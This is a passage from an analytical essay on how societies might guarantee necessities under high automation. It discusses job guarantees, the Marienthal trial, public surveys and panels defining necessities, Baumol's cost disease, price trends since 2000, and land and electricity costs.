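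Mises is too quick to conclude that, because needs are vague, shares must be equal. A government can fix a list, as the Goodmans did with their five items, and leave all other goods unequal. Menger thought the right could coexist with private property as a kind of mortgage on national income, paid before owners received anything. But he conceded that the mortgage would take so much of the owners' income that all property would soon become collective. Whether that happens depends on the size of the mortgage. If the list costs 15,000 a head in a country that produces 60,000 a head, it takes a quarter of output. If machines raise output to 600,000 a head and the list still costs 15,000, it takes 2.5%. Mises's objection therefore gets weaker with automation, unless the cost of the list grows as fast as output.

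Mises also rejected a right to work. He argued that in a market free of interference by governments and unions, unemployment is a temporary effect of economic change, which wage adjustments tend to remove. He added that even a socialist state could not promise people work in their usual trade, since it would have to move them to wherever it needed them.

Some free-market writers today would give more help than either man. The Adam Smith Institute, a London think tank, argues in an undated article that new jobs replace the ones machines destroy, and that people who expect otherwise commit the "lump of labour fallacy" of assuming there is a fixed amount of work to do. It still favours a negative income tax, partly because a taxi driver cannot easily retrain as a coder. The Institute expects demand for coders to grow, which is no longer safe to assume now that AI writes so much code.

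### Steering technology towards new work

Acemoglu doubts that the market will produce enough good jobs on its own. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They explain pay largely by how scarce a worker's expertise is. An American air traffic controller earns about $145,000 a year and a school crossing guard about $40,000, although both prevent collisions, because almost anyone can learn the guard's job in a few days. A new technology's effect on pay therefore depends on what it does to scarce expertise.

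| Type of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter, which lets a technician do work that once took a nurse or doctor | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | Could rise or fall |
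| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which need skilled installers | Rises | Rises |

Only technology that creates new tasks is clearly pro-worker. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940, and Acemoglu and colleagues think such new work is the main reason automation has not pushed labour's share of income towards zero. But since 1980 much of the new work has been in professional and managerial jobs, which seldom suited the factory and office workers whose tasks machines took over. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

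Firms may choose automation even when it makes them less productive. Suppose a skilled mechanic produces 100,000 a year and earns 80,000, leaving the firm 20,000. With a new tool, an untrained person can do the job, producing 90,000 and earning 50,000, so the firm keeps 40,000. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the AI industry's ambition to build machines that exceed all human abilities, which draws money away from tools that help people.

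They suggest nine policies. One would tax hiring and training no more heavily than buying software, which the American tax code now favours. The government pays 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill, so it could set goals for AI that supports nurses and doctors, and pay for care by nurse practitioners who use it. Other measures include research grants, stricter merger control, looser licensing rules and legal protection for workers whose expertise firms use to train AI.

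The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, shares the aim of more equal outcomes but says he still does not know what pro-worker AI is. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no plan from Washington can direct. One of Acemoglu and colleagues' comparisons supports these critics. They praise an AI assistant that guides cleaners and criticise the app Amazon uses to monitor its delivery drivers, but guess that the underlying technologies differ little. An official awarding a grant could hardly tell in advance how an employer would use such a tool. Taxing labour and software equally does not require this prediction, so it is one of the safer proposals.

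### A job for anyone who wants one

Under a job guarantee, the state offers paid work to anyone who asks for it. The American economist Hyman Minsky proposed it to steady the economy, because the public workforce would grow in recessions, when firms lay people off, and shrink in booms. Tcherneva (2026), in *After the Wreckage*, wants it to set a permanent standard for all employment, with a base wage of $20 an hour, health care, paid leave and predictable hours. A full-time year of 2,080 hours would pay $41,600, about 2.6 times the $16,000 that Widerquist's basic income would give each adult, but only people who took the job would receive the wage.

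Tcherneva expects the offer to improve private jobs too. An Uber driver who could leave for a steady job delivering meals to old people would stay only if Uber offered better terms. The public workers would also supply necessities by building homes or staffing clinics and child care centres, so her plan combines guaranteed wages with something close to universal basic services.

Tcherneva cites programmes in Argentina, India, France and South Africa as evidence that governments can find useful work for large numbers of people. Argentina's government later moved women from its programme onto cash payments, although the women preferred the jobs. She attributes the flaws of such schemes to inadequate funding and weak political commitment. That may be right, but it also makes the idea hard to test, since supporters could blame any disappointing result on the same causes.

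### The Marienthal trial

An Austrian trial provides better evidence. Marienthal, a settlement in the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, is famous for a 1933 study of what happened after its only large factory closed and most residents lost their jobs. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates a job guarantee that the regional employment service ran there from October 2020 to March 2024.

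The service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. Participants trained for about eight weeks. Some then took subsidised jobs with private employers, and most of the others joined a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, maintained public gardens and helped elderly residents. Jobs paid at least the minimum under collective agreements, about €1,500 a month in 2020, when the average wage in the municipality was €3,308. Participants could refuse a job without penalty, but nobody offered one after the training did. Of the 112 people eligible over the whole period, 80 found work, 45 of them in the social enterprise.

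Kasy and Lehner grouped the first 62 participants into 31 pairs with similar ages, education, health and work histories. They randomly chose one person from each pair to start work four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early starters had begun, they compared the two groups. They also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns.

| Outcome | With the guarantee | Without it | Comparison |
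|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | Early and late starters |
| Index of the benefits of work, such as daily structure and social contact (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.57 | Early and late starters |
| Days in work over three and a half years | 771 | 216 | Similar towns |
| Days in unsubsidised jobs, excluding self-employment | 198 | 169 | Similar towns |
| Public spending per person per month | €1,092 | €850 | Similar towns |

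About 93% of the extra days in work were in subsidised jobs, so the programme mostly created jobs and moved few people into ordinary ones. The survey had only about 20 respondents in each group and showed no clear effect on physical health, anxiety or depression.

To measure the programme's effects on the whole town, Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a "synthetic" version of it, a weighted average of similar towns, and fixed the weights before the programme began. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to this benchmark. Short-term unemployment did not rise systematically, so there is no sign that the guaranteed jobs displaced other workers. Total unemployment was about one percentage point lower, but this evidence is weaker because roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did even better against their own benchmarks.

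Up to December 2022, the programme cost an extra €388 per participant per month and raised participants' incomes by €390. The state recovered some of the cost through taxes and social insurance contributions. But a cash payment of €388 would have raised incomes by nearly as much, so the case for offering jobs instead of cash depends on the other benefits to participants and the value of their work to the town.

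The trial was also small, serving 112 people in a place with a labour force of about 4,000. Most people in the surrounding economy had jobs and paid taxes. High automation would look more like Marienthal in the 1930s, when most people in the town lost their jobs.

### If wages do not hold up

Hayek, Mises and Acemoglu all assume that most people will keep earning enough for necessities. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* suggests that this may be true only for a time. AI would at first cause the familiar shift of workers from old jobs to new ones, and later do most valuable work at a fraction of the cost. Some economic models also predict that human wages would collapse.

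Mises's wage adjustments could then remove unemployment without removing poverty, because his argument does not rule out wages falling below the cost of food once people have to work as cheaply as machines. Falling prices might make up for the lower pay, though they would not help people who have no money. For example, a wage that fell by two-thirds would still buy a third more if prices fell by three-quarters.

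Relief would continue, but it would have to cover far more people. Mises offered it to those unfit for work, which would exclude a healthy person whose work nobody would pay for. Hayek asked only for proof of need, so his minimum would cover that person. If nearly everybody could prove need, that minimum would be close to a universal guarantee with an income test. His compulsory insurance would work badly, because people pay premiums out of their wages and most would be claiming at once.

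Acemoglu and colleagues assume that machines exceeding all human abilities are a distant prospect, but they admit they cannot rule them out and sensibly recommend preparing for several futures. Their case for collaboration, however, depends partly on AI being too unreliable to work alone, a weakness its developers are trying to fix. If machines could learn each new task as well as people could, creating new tasks would no longer raise wages. Steering AI's development might still delay this, and workers with legal rights over their expertise could earn something from those rights after losing their jobs.

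Tcherneva's $20 wage could last longest, because the state sets it and could pay for it by taxing the owners of machines. It would no longer put pressure on private employers, since they would not need to compete for workers. If machines could do the guaranteed jobs more cheaply, most of the $20 would amount to a cash benefit that people had to turn up to collect, which is close to the "unreal" work that Gorz rejected. The guarantee would be easiest to defend for work that people prefer a person to do, such as keeping an elderly neighbour company.

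## Who decides what is necessary

Hayek's relief for the needy, the Goodmans' five provisions and a full basic income all depend on a judgement about what people need. Researchers have made that judgement by consulting experts, polling the public, asking small panels to agree on a budget, and calculating how much energy a decent life takes. Their lists overlap on food and warmth but differ on much else. Governments have also written lists into law, and the British one has led to years of litigation over how to classify marshmallows.

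### Expert budgets and energy budgets

The British social reformer Seebohm Rowntree drew up an early expert budget for his study of York in 1899. He took the calories that nutrition scientists thought people needed, priced a very cheap diet that supplied them, and added rent and small sums for clothing and fuel. A couple with three children needed 21s 8d a week. Rowntree knew that a family on this budget could never take a bus, buy a newspaper or post a letter to a child who had left home.

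The American poverty line dates from the 1960s, when Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, multiplied the cost of a cheap but adequate diet by three, because a 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their income on food. The government still uses her line, adjusted for inflation, and its 2026 guideline for a family of four is $33,000. But families now spend roughly an eighth of their budgets on food, as Engel's law would predict, so the same method today would mean multiplying by about eight. Experts can say fairly precisely how much food people need, but Orshansky based the allowance for everything else on what families spent in 1955.

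More recent expert lists cover the whole world and estimate the energy the goods require. In 2020 Joel Millward-Hopkins and three colleagues listed what they thought a decent life required, including 15 square metres of living space per person, schools, hospitals, transport, a phone for everyone over ten and a computer for each household. They calculated that making and running all this with very efficient technology would take 15.3 gigajoules per person per year in 2050, or about 4,250 kilowatt-hours. The total would be less than 40% of the world's present energy use, even with a larger population. In 2024 Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan estimated that about 30% of current energy and resource use could give 8.5 billion people a decent standard of living.

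These estimates are good evidence that the planet could supply a modest list to all 8.5 billion people. Nobody asked people whether 15 square metres was enough, so the estimates are no evidence that they would accept the list.

### What a majority calls necessary

Mack and Lansley (1985), in *Poor Britain*, let the public decide what is necessary. Their 1983 Breadline Britain survey was designed to find out what standard of living society as a whole considers unacceptable. Interviewers showed people a list of goods and activities and asked which ones all adults should be able to afford. An item counted as a necessity if more than half of respondents chose it.

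The public's list of necessities goes well beyond Rowntree's. *Attitudes to necessities 1983-2012*, by Mack and Lansley, reports that in the 2012 round 90% chose visiting friends or family in hospital, 80% chose celebrations on special occasions, and 78% chose attending weddings and funerals. Like Smith's linen shirt, these items meet social needs more than nutritional ones. Support for a telephone rose from 43% in 1983 to 77%, making it a necessity by majority view, while support for a roast joint or its vegetarian equivalent fell from a majority to 36%. Support for a home computer rose from 5% in 1990 to 40%, still short of a majority, so it counted as a luxury.

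A simple majority is weak agreement. An item with 51% support goes on the list although nearly half the public thinks people can do without it, and a small swing can take it off. Respondents also choose only from items the researchers selected, and they give up nothing by calling an item necessary.

The British government now uses a stricter version to measure child poverty. Researchers at the London School of Economics reviewed the official questions, and analysts then picked 13 items that at least 85% of respondents had called necessities. *Deep material poverty* (2025) lists them:

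- **For the household:** paying regular bills without cutting back on essentials, saving for unexpected costs, replacing a broken appliance, a home in good repair, warmth in cold weather, no damp, working heating and plumbing, and reliable transport.
- **For children:** three meals a day, fresh fruit or vegetables every day, comfortable clothes, toys suited to their age, and somewhere to do homework.

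The analysts left out nine candidate items, including home internet, a computer, school trips and a yearly break away from home. A child counts as being in deep material poverty if the family cannot afford four or more of the 13 items they kept. In 2024–25, 1.9 million children, or 13%, were in deep material poverty, according to *Households Below Average Income* (2026).

The list picks up hardship that income figures miss. In 2023–24, about 0.9 million of the 2.0 million children in deep material poverty lived in families with incomes above the usual low-income line, which is 60% of median income after housing costs. Debt, disability or high bills can leave such families without necessities. The answers are partly subjective, though, because families differ in what they consider unaffordable.

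### Panels that agree on a budget

Researchers at Loughborough University have produced the Minimum Income Standard since 2008, using group discussions instead of a vote to decide what is necessary. For the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026), they recruited 13 groups of seven to nine people in cities such as Leeds, Cardiff and Edinburgh. Each group, such as parents or pensioners, discussed what a household like its members' own needs. A nutritionist checked the menus, and energy specialists calculated how much fuel was needed.

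Groups write the list from scratch every four years, most recently in 2024. Two years later, new groups review it, and they can change an item only if they give a clear reason and reach consensus. The researchers then price everything on the list in shops.

| Household | Earnings needed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single adult | £31,500 |
| Lone parent with two children | £67,600 |
| Couple with two children | £77,400 between them |

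This list is far more generous than the 13 items. It includes a second-hand car for families with children, a modest amount of alcohol, a holiday in Britain and home internet, which groups have considered essential since 2014. In 2026 the groups decided that every household should have Netflix with adverts or something similar, at £5.99 a month. A woman in Norwich said she had felt left out when people talked about a series she could not watch. In Bristol, a man asked whether hair braiding was a luxury. A mother of mixed-heritage children told him it was not, and the groups kept the budget for it.

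The largest change in 2026 was that the groups assumed, for the first time, that every household would rent privately. This had little to do with rising expectations, because the groups still thought social housing was good enough but did not believe people could get it in a reasonable time. The change raised the earnings a lone parent with two children needs by about £7,800. The groups also extended to pensioners a £200 yearly allowance for private health care while people wait for the NHS. Commenting on the housing change, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation suggested that people increasingly doubt whether they can count on the state, according to Loughborough University's *Difficulty accessing socially rented homes means some families need close to £8,000*. The cost of the list therefore depends on which public services work, and a government could reduce it by building homes.

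What counts as necessary also depends on whether people have jobs. The groups budget for ten hours of child care a day for toddlers, plus after-school and holiday clubs, so that parents can work full time. Under high automation, most parents would not need these, and families would need considerably less income. The pensioner groups already budget for a decent life without a job, but people who lost their work in their thirties might list different things.

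### Fifty years of asking about air conditioning

Since 1973, American pollsters have asked people, in much the same way, whether an item is a necessity or a luxury they could do without. Taylor, Funk and Clark (2006) collected the early results in *Luxury or Necessity?*. The later columns come from Pew Research Center's *Luxury or Necessity?* (2009) and a 2010 table in MediaPost's *Landlines and Television Sets Losing Importance* (2010). A few 2009 figures are also calculated by subtraction from the MediaPost table.

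| Percentage calling it a necessity | 1973 | 1983 | 1996 | 2006 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 90 | 91 | 93 | 91 | 88 | 86 |
| Home air conditioning | 26 | 38 | 51 | 70 | 54 | 55 |
| Clothes dryer | 54 | 69 | 62 | 83 | 66 | 59 |
| Television | 57 | 64 | 59 | 64 | 52 | 42 |
| Microwave | | | 32 | 68 | 47 | 45 |
| Home computer | | 4 | 26 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Mobile phone | | | | 49 | 49 | 47 |
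| High-speed internet | | | | 29 | 31 | 34 |

Under a majority rule, air conditioning became a necessity around 1996, and the microwave had become one by 2006 but no longer was by 2009. Under the British government's 85% rule, the car would have qualified every time, and no other item in the table ever would have. A strict threshold gives a more stable list because it excludes most of the items people disagree about.

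Between 1996 and 2006, every significant change in how Americans classed household items was towards necessity. Richer people also considered more items necessary. About 45% of adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more called at least ten of 14 items necessities, compared with 15% of those with less than $30,000. Climate mattered too. In the Sunbelt, the hot southern states, 84% of people considered air conditioning a necessity, compared with 61% elsewhere.

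People called fewer things necessities during the recession. Pew Research Center found this change in every income group, including among people the recession had not hurt. A difference in sampling may explain part of the fall, because the 2006 survey reached only people with landlines and the 2009 survey included mobile phones. But the share who called the microwave a necessity fell by 21 points, which is too much for sampling alone to explain.

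Technology also moves items off the list of necessities. Ipsos' *We are getting less domestic and more tech focused* (2025) repeated a 2011 survey that asked Americans what they had and needed. One in four said they needed a sewing machine in 2011, and one in ten did in 2025. By then, respondents considered smartphones and home broadband as necessary as cars.

### Soda, parotas and marshmallows

Laws have to define necessities precisely, because a cashier must know whether a benefit card covers an item. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the American scheme often called food stamps, lets people buy any food for home consumption except alcohol, tobacco and hot meals. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture refused New York City's request to exclude sugary drinks. It reversed this policy in May 2025 and gave Nebraska a waiver to bar soda and energy drinks. By December 2025 it had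 approved waivers for 18 states, and the first bans took effect in January 2026.

Some states ban only drinks, and others also ban sweets. Iowa took its definitions from its sales tax, under which a sweet that contains flour is not candy, so a wafer bar is allowed and a plain chocolate bar is not.

Supporters of banning soda purchases with food benefits argue that a nutrition programme should not pay for products that make people ill. Opponents say the bans single out the poor for habits that most Americans share. A US Department of Agriculture study of 2011 purchases supports the opponents' claim about shared habits, since soft drinks took about 5% of grocery spending in households on the programme and 4% in others. Most recipients also spend some of their own money on food and can still buy soda with it. If automation left people with no earnings, they could not, and a ban would restrict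 them much more than it restricts most recipients now.

In September 2025, India changed which goods it taxes as luxuries. It replaced most of its goods and services tax rates with two, 5% and 18%, and added a 40% rate for luxury and "sin" goods. The tax on air conditioners and small cars fell from 28% to 18%, while larger cars moved to the 40% rate. Clothes costing up to 2,500 rupees are taxed at 5% and more expensive ones at 18%. The 40% rate also applies to fizzy drinks, which few people would call a luxury. Lawmakers who write such lists tend to confuse goods that people don't need with goods they disapprove of.

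In 2020 a tax authority in Karnataka ruled that packaged parota, a layered flatbread, was not roti, so it was taxed at 18% instead of 5%. The reform also ended this dispute by exempting both breads.

Britain charges no VAT on most food and 20% on confectionery, which by law includes sweetened food "normally eaten with the fingers". The importer Innovative Bites sold very large American marshmallows, meant for roasting over a fire, without charging VAT, and the tax authority demanded about £473,000. A tribunal decided in 2022 that the marshmallows counted as ordinary food, not confectionery, and a higher tribunal agreed. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal sent the case back because neither tribunal had decided whether people normally ate them with their fingers. The judges applied the statute sensibly, but it is absurd for the law to base a tax bill on a distinction that has no bearing on anyone's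 health or income.

### Whether access to AI is becoming a necessity

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But CPTV's *A handful of American households pay for AI* reports that only 3% of households pay for AI for personal use. Widespread use does not prove need. In 2006, 98% of American households had a television, but only 64% of adults called it a necessity. The British panels of 2026 specified smartphones, broadband, laptops and streaming, but their lists for phones and home technology include no AI service.

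Broadband suggests how AI could become a necessity. In 2006 only 29% of Americans thought they needed broadband, but it became hard to do without as schools, employers and public offices began to assume that everyone was online. AI would follow the same path if teachers set work that assumed students had an assistant, or if agencies replaced their staff with systems that people could deal with only through one. Free versions may be enough for those purposes, but not where people compete, as in a lawsuit or for one of few remaining jobs, because an assistant's value there depends partly on how good rivals' assistants are. A guarantee of basic access would still leave an advantage to whoever could pay for more.

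Estonia's government has begun to provide access to AI through AI Leap, a partnership with private companies that started in the 2025 school year. The programme set out to give 20,000 upper-secondary pupils free AI tools and to train their teachers. The government treats AI as part of schooling, much like a textbook, and has not promised it to every adult.

### Could a country agree on a stable list?

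Researchers could test the factual part of this dispute. They could ask separate panels to list necessities without seeing earlier lists, then compare the results. They could also ask rich and poor people the same questions for decades and see whether their answers converge. The most useful test would follow a population whose income suddenly rose, to see whether its list of necessities grew as fast.

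The evidence so far supports a small, stable core of necessities. At least 85% of British respondents agreed that 13 items were necessary, and the 2026 panels left the clothing list unchanged. The clothing result is weaker evidence, because the rules keep any item that a group cannot agree to change. Outside the core, items have moved on or off the list within ten years, and the microwave did so within three. Gough's theory allows for this by holding needs fixed while the goods that meet them vary, but a government has to provide specific goods.

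Another part of the dispute is about values, so no survey will settle it. Gkouvas (2025), in *The Social Minimum as a Distributive Concern*, points out that "minimum" usually refers to having enough, while "basic" often refers to people's equal standing. Someone who cares about having enough might be content with the 13 items, but someone who cares about equal standing will want the Netflix subscription, and will want to revise the list whenever most other people get something new.

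The recession result is the most worrying one for high automation. If machines made most people richer, the American surveys suggest that people would consider more things necessary, and a guarantee fixed in advance would soon seem too small. If most people grew poorer while a few owners prospered, the public might consider fewer things necessary. A government that set its guarantee by opinion poll would then promise people less just as they lost the means to buy the rest themselves.

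## Whether automation makes necessities cheap

If machines made necessities almost free, countries could stop arguing about which goods to guarantee and how to pay for them. Musk's forecast that robots will build a castle for anyone who wants one implies prices roughly that low. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that pace, a rent of $1,000 a month would fall to about $1 in twenty years.

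The argument that automation will make necessities cheap is that labour makes up most of the cost of most things. The price of a loaf of bread covers the wages of the baker, the driver and the shop assistant, and helps pay for an oven that other people earned wages to build. Machines that replaced all these people cheaply would cut costs at every stage. But some prices also include the cost of land, a patent or a place at a sought-after university, and cheap labour does not produce more of those.

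### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why some services get more expensive as machines improve. In live music, their best-known example, a string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players expect modern wages. Economists call the resulting rise in price Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose an hour of work pays 20 and produces either one television or one hour of child care. Factories then improve until an hour of work makes ten televisions, and factory wages rise tenfold with output. Nurseries have to match factory pay or lose their staff.

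| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | 20 | 200 |
| Price of a television | 20 | 20 |
| Price of an hour of care | 20 | 200 |
| Work needed to buy a television | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Work needed to buy an hour of care | 1 hour | 1 hour |

Care is now ten times as expensive relative to televisions. The ratio would be the same if wages had stayed at 20, since a television would then cost 2 and an hour of care 20.

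Working people can buy as much care as before and have more left over for televisions. The higher price of care harms people whose income does not rise with wages. A pensioner with a fixed 400 a month could buy 20 hours of care before the change and only 2 after it. A basic income would lose its value in the same way if the government adjusted it only for the price of factory goods.

The cost disease also limits how far the cost of living can fall while only factories improve. A household that buys ten televisions' worth of factory goods and ten hours of care each month at first needs 20 hours of work to pay for them. Once the factory goods take a tenth as much work to buy, it needs 11 hours. Even if they became free, it would still need 10 hours of work to pay for the care.

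Automating care would remove this limit. If robots did nine-tenths of the work, an hour of care would take six minutes of a person's time, the same as a television, and the household would need only two hours of work a month, plus whatever the robots cost. Cost disease results from uneven progress, and high automation by definition makes progress much more even.

Some people would still want a human carer for a toddler or a dying parent. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) describe "nostalgic jobs", in which employers hire people simply because they are human. If wages collapsed in other jobs, many people would compete for the nostalgic ones, and human care might become cheap too. That would help anyone with dividends or a guaranteed income, but carers who relied on their wages would be poor.

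### American prices since 2000

The United States has long official price records for both necessities and luxuries. Neufeld (2026), in *Charted*, compiled the price changes up to September 2025. The rent figures in the table come from the *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The television and tuition figures are calculated from Official Data's *Televisions inflation, 1950–2026* and *College tuition inflation, 1977–2026*. The figures for clothing, day care and overall prices come from the investment website Advisor Perspectives.

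| Item | Change in price since 2000 | Measured up to |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions | −98% | 2026 |
| Toys | −74% | September 2025 |
| Clothing | +3% | July 2026 |
| All consumer prices | +98% | July 2026 |
| Food and drink | +104% | September 2025 |
| Housing | +111% | September 2025 |
| Medical care | +129% | September 2025 |
| Rent | +138% | Late 2025 |
| Day care and preschool | More than +160% | July 2026 |
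| College tuition | +193% | 2026 |
| Hospital services | +275% | September 2025 |

The starting points differ by a few months and the end points by up to a year, which matters little for changes this large. The World Economic Forum's *The things we really need are getting more expensive* (2016) quotes the sociologist Joseph Cohen, who calls America a place where "luxuries are cheap and necessities costly". The figures mostly fit this description, but clothing, a necessity, has hardly risen in price, and food has risen only slightly faster than prices in general.

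The measured fall in television prices is partly due to how statisticians treat quality. When a new model has a better picture, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the index, counts the improvement as a price cut. A 98% fall would bring a $1,000 television from 2000 down to about $19, but no shop sells a new one for that. TechSpot's *TV prices have fallen more than 90% since 2000* reports that large sets which cost about $1,000 in 2000 have sold for as little as $200 in Black Friday sales. That is still a large fall, but a poor household needs $200 to buy one.

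Medical care has the opposite problem, because the official index does not adjust for better treatment, according to Our World in Data's *Price changes in consumer goods and services in the United States*. Some treatments have become cheaper once researchers account for quality. A patient who survives an illness that would have been fatal in 2000 gets something new for the higher price. But patients cannot choose to buy the medicine of 2000 at its 2000 price, so the bill is still a problem for people who cannot afford it.

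The tuition figure exaggerates what students pay, because the Bureau uses listed prices and ignores grants. It also obscures a slowdown after 2015. The higher-education researcher Robert Kelchen, in *College Prices Have Not Risen Dramatically in the Last Decade*, finds that listed prices doubled after inflation between 1995 and 2015 but have not risen since. In Official Data's series, tuition rose by 20% between 2016 and 2026, about half as much as consumer prices overall. Staff still did most of the teaching, so the cost disease cannot be the only influence on price. Tuition growth has recently picked up, reaching 4% in the year to September 2026 against 3.7% for all prices, according to US Inflation Calculator.

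Affordability also depends on wages. The National Interest's *Why TVs Have Gotten Cheaper Over Time* quotes the economist Mark Perry's calculation that American wages rose by 87% between 2000 and the middle of 2021, while prices rose by 60%, so an average hour of work bought about 17% more. People who lived on a payment linked to the general price index got none of that gain. Suppose such a payment was 1,000 a month in 2000, with 400 going on rent. At the rates in the table, the payment would now be 1,984 and the rent 952, so rent would take 48% of the payment, up from 40%.

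The general index also obscures costs that fall on only some households. Day care and preschool make up just under 0.7% of it because it averages over everyone, including people without children (Fortune, 2026). A 10% rise in the price of day care therefore adds less than 0.1 percentage points to measured inflation, but it raises total costs by 2% for a family that spends a fifth of its budget on day care.

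### Why some prices fell and others rose

Baumol's theory fits the broad pattern well. FRED Blog's *Long-term price trends* shows that American prices have risen less for goods than for services over about 40 years, and hospitals and nurseries still depend on staff time. Perry's chart points to foreign competition as another possible explanation. Countries can import toys and televisions from wherever they are cheapest, but they cannot import a hospital stay. The two explanations are hard to separate because many services that are hard to automate are also hard to import. Neufeld also blames mergers that leave customers with fewer providers.

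AI's effect on these prices depends on why they are high. If the cause is staff time, machines that save it should lower prices. If the cause is weak competition, a hospital group could replace half its staff and keep the savings as profit. Rules can also block savings. Where the law requires one adult for every few babies, a nursery that buys robots still has to employ that many adults.

Food looks more promising. According to the Department of Agriculture, farmers receive about 16 cents of each dollar Americans spend on food. The rest pays for processing, transport, shops and restaurants, where machines could do much of the work. If automation cut those costs by 90% and farming got no cheaper, a dollar's worth of food would cost about 24 cents. This is a best case, because shops and restaurants also pay for rent and energy.

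An AI tutor could make learning very cheap, but students also pay for a degree that employers respect. Because such a degree is a positional good, cheaper teaching would not lower its price.

### Land and the cost of housing

Rent is harder to cut than the price of food because much of it pays for land. Suppose a home rents for 1,000 a month, half for the land and half for the building. If robots cut the cost of building and maintaining homes by 90%, the building's share would fall to 50 and the rent to 550, and even if the building were free, the rent would still be 500.

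The price of land would also change. Tenants who saved 450 a month could use the money to outbid each other for homes where they most want to live, and landlords would collect it. But cheap construction would make it worthwhile to build more homes on each plot.

| | Land | Building | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Building costs fall by 90% | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Building costs fall by 90% and land becomes 90% dearer | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
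| Building costs fall by 90% and twice as many homes fit on the plot | 250 | 50 | 300 |

Which of these happens depends a good deal on planning law, since only governments can permit taller buildings. Self-driving cars could also help by making long commutes less tiresome, which would bring more distant land into use. The Goodmans thought living in a great city was a luxury partly because its land was scarce, and more productive robots don't change that. But where land is plentiful and cheap, the building is almost the whole cost of a home, and the optimists' forecast could be nearly right.

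The land cost matters most if wages fall. If a worker's pay of 3,000 a month fell by 90%, in line with the cost of building, the remaining 300 would not cover even the reduced rent of 550. Korinek and Juelfs define labour as economically redundant when the machines that replace a worker cost less than the worker needs to survive. Cheaper necessities postpone that point by lowering the cost of survival, but they cannot prevent it if land stays expensive while machines keep getting cheaper.

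### Competition with machines for land and energy

Automation could even make land and energy more expensive. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in a 2019 book chapter that machines may compete with people for resources whose supply is fixed. According to Korinek (2021), the short-run gains from automation would go to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as skilled labour and existing capital. In the long run, people can build more machines but not more land, so the gains would go to the owners of land and energy.

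This could make people poorer. Suppose a hectare of land grows enough food for ten people, robots farm it at no cost, and each person pays the owner 500 a year, or 5,000 in total. A company then offers the owner 20,000 a year to cover the field with solar panels for its computers. The owner will keep growing food only if it also brings in 20,000, so the ten people would have to pay 2,000 each, four times as much as before, even though growing the food takes no labour. They may be able to pay if they own shares in the company, but may not if they live on wages that machines have pushed down.

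The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how much land and energy the machines would use. Data centres occupy a tiny fraction of the world's land today. The sunlight reaching the earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people use, so power would run short only if people built generators too slowly, which is the more immediate risk, or if the machine economy grew enormously. A tax on land, which Korinek and Juelfs also favour, would let the public recover some of the gain.

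American electricity bills are an early, small-scale test. Electricity prices rose by 4.6% in the year to March 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) put the rise in all prices at 3.4% in the year to July. The link to data centres is clearest in the region run by PJM, a grid operator that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, and the cost reaches households through their bills. It paid about $29 per megawatt per day for the year from June 2024, $270 for the next year and $329 for the year from June 2026, the most the rules allowed.

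PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for the middle of those three years to existing and expected data centres. That is about $140 per person in the region, though businesses pay a large part of it. Here the owners of machines have bid up the price of something households need, much as Korinek and Stiglitz feared.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, however, found in 2025 that across the United States, the states where electricity demand had grown most over the previous five years tended to have smaller price rises than others. A grid has large fixed costs, so a new customer who helps to pay for them can lower everyone else's bill. Both findings can be true because extra demand is cheap to serve while there is spare capacity and expensive once the region needs new power stations and lines. Land for solar panels is not yet the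 constraint, so the PJM price rises may reverse when construction catches up. Households would still pay the higher prices until then, and poorer households spend a larger share of their income on electricity.

### Which buyers innovation serves

Companies also have some choice over which goods they make cheaper. The economist Xavier Jaravel examined American retail sales from 2004 to 2015 and found that prices, adjusted for quality, rose 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly for high-income households than for low-income ones. That gap adds up to about 7% over a decade.

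Jaravel argues that as the number of rich households grew, companies developed more products for them, such as organic food and craft beer, and competition among the new products held prices down. To check that demand was the cause, he looked at changes in the size of age and income groups that were unrelated to the products themselves. Where a group grew, companies introduced more of the goods it bought, and those goods became relatively cheaper. His data cover shop purchases but not rent or medical care, so they provide little evidence about the largest bills.

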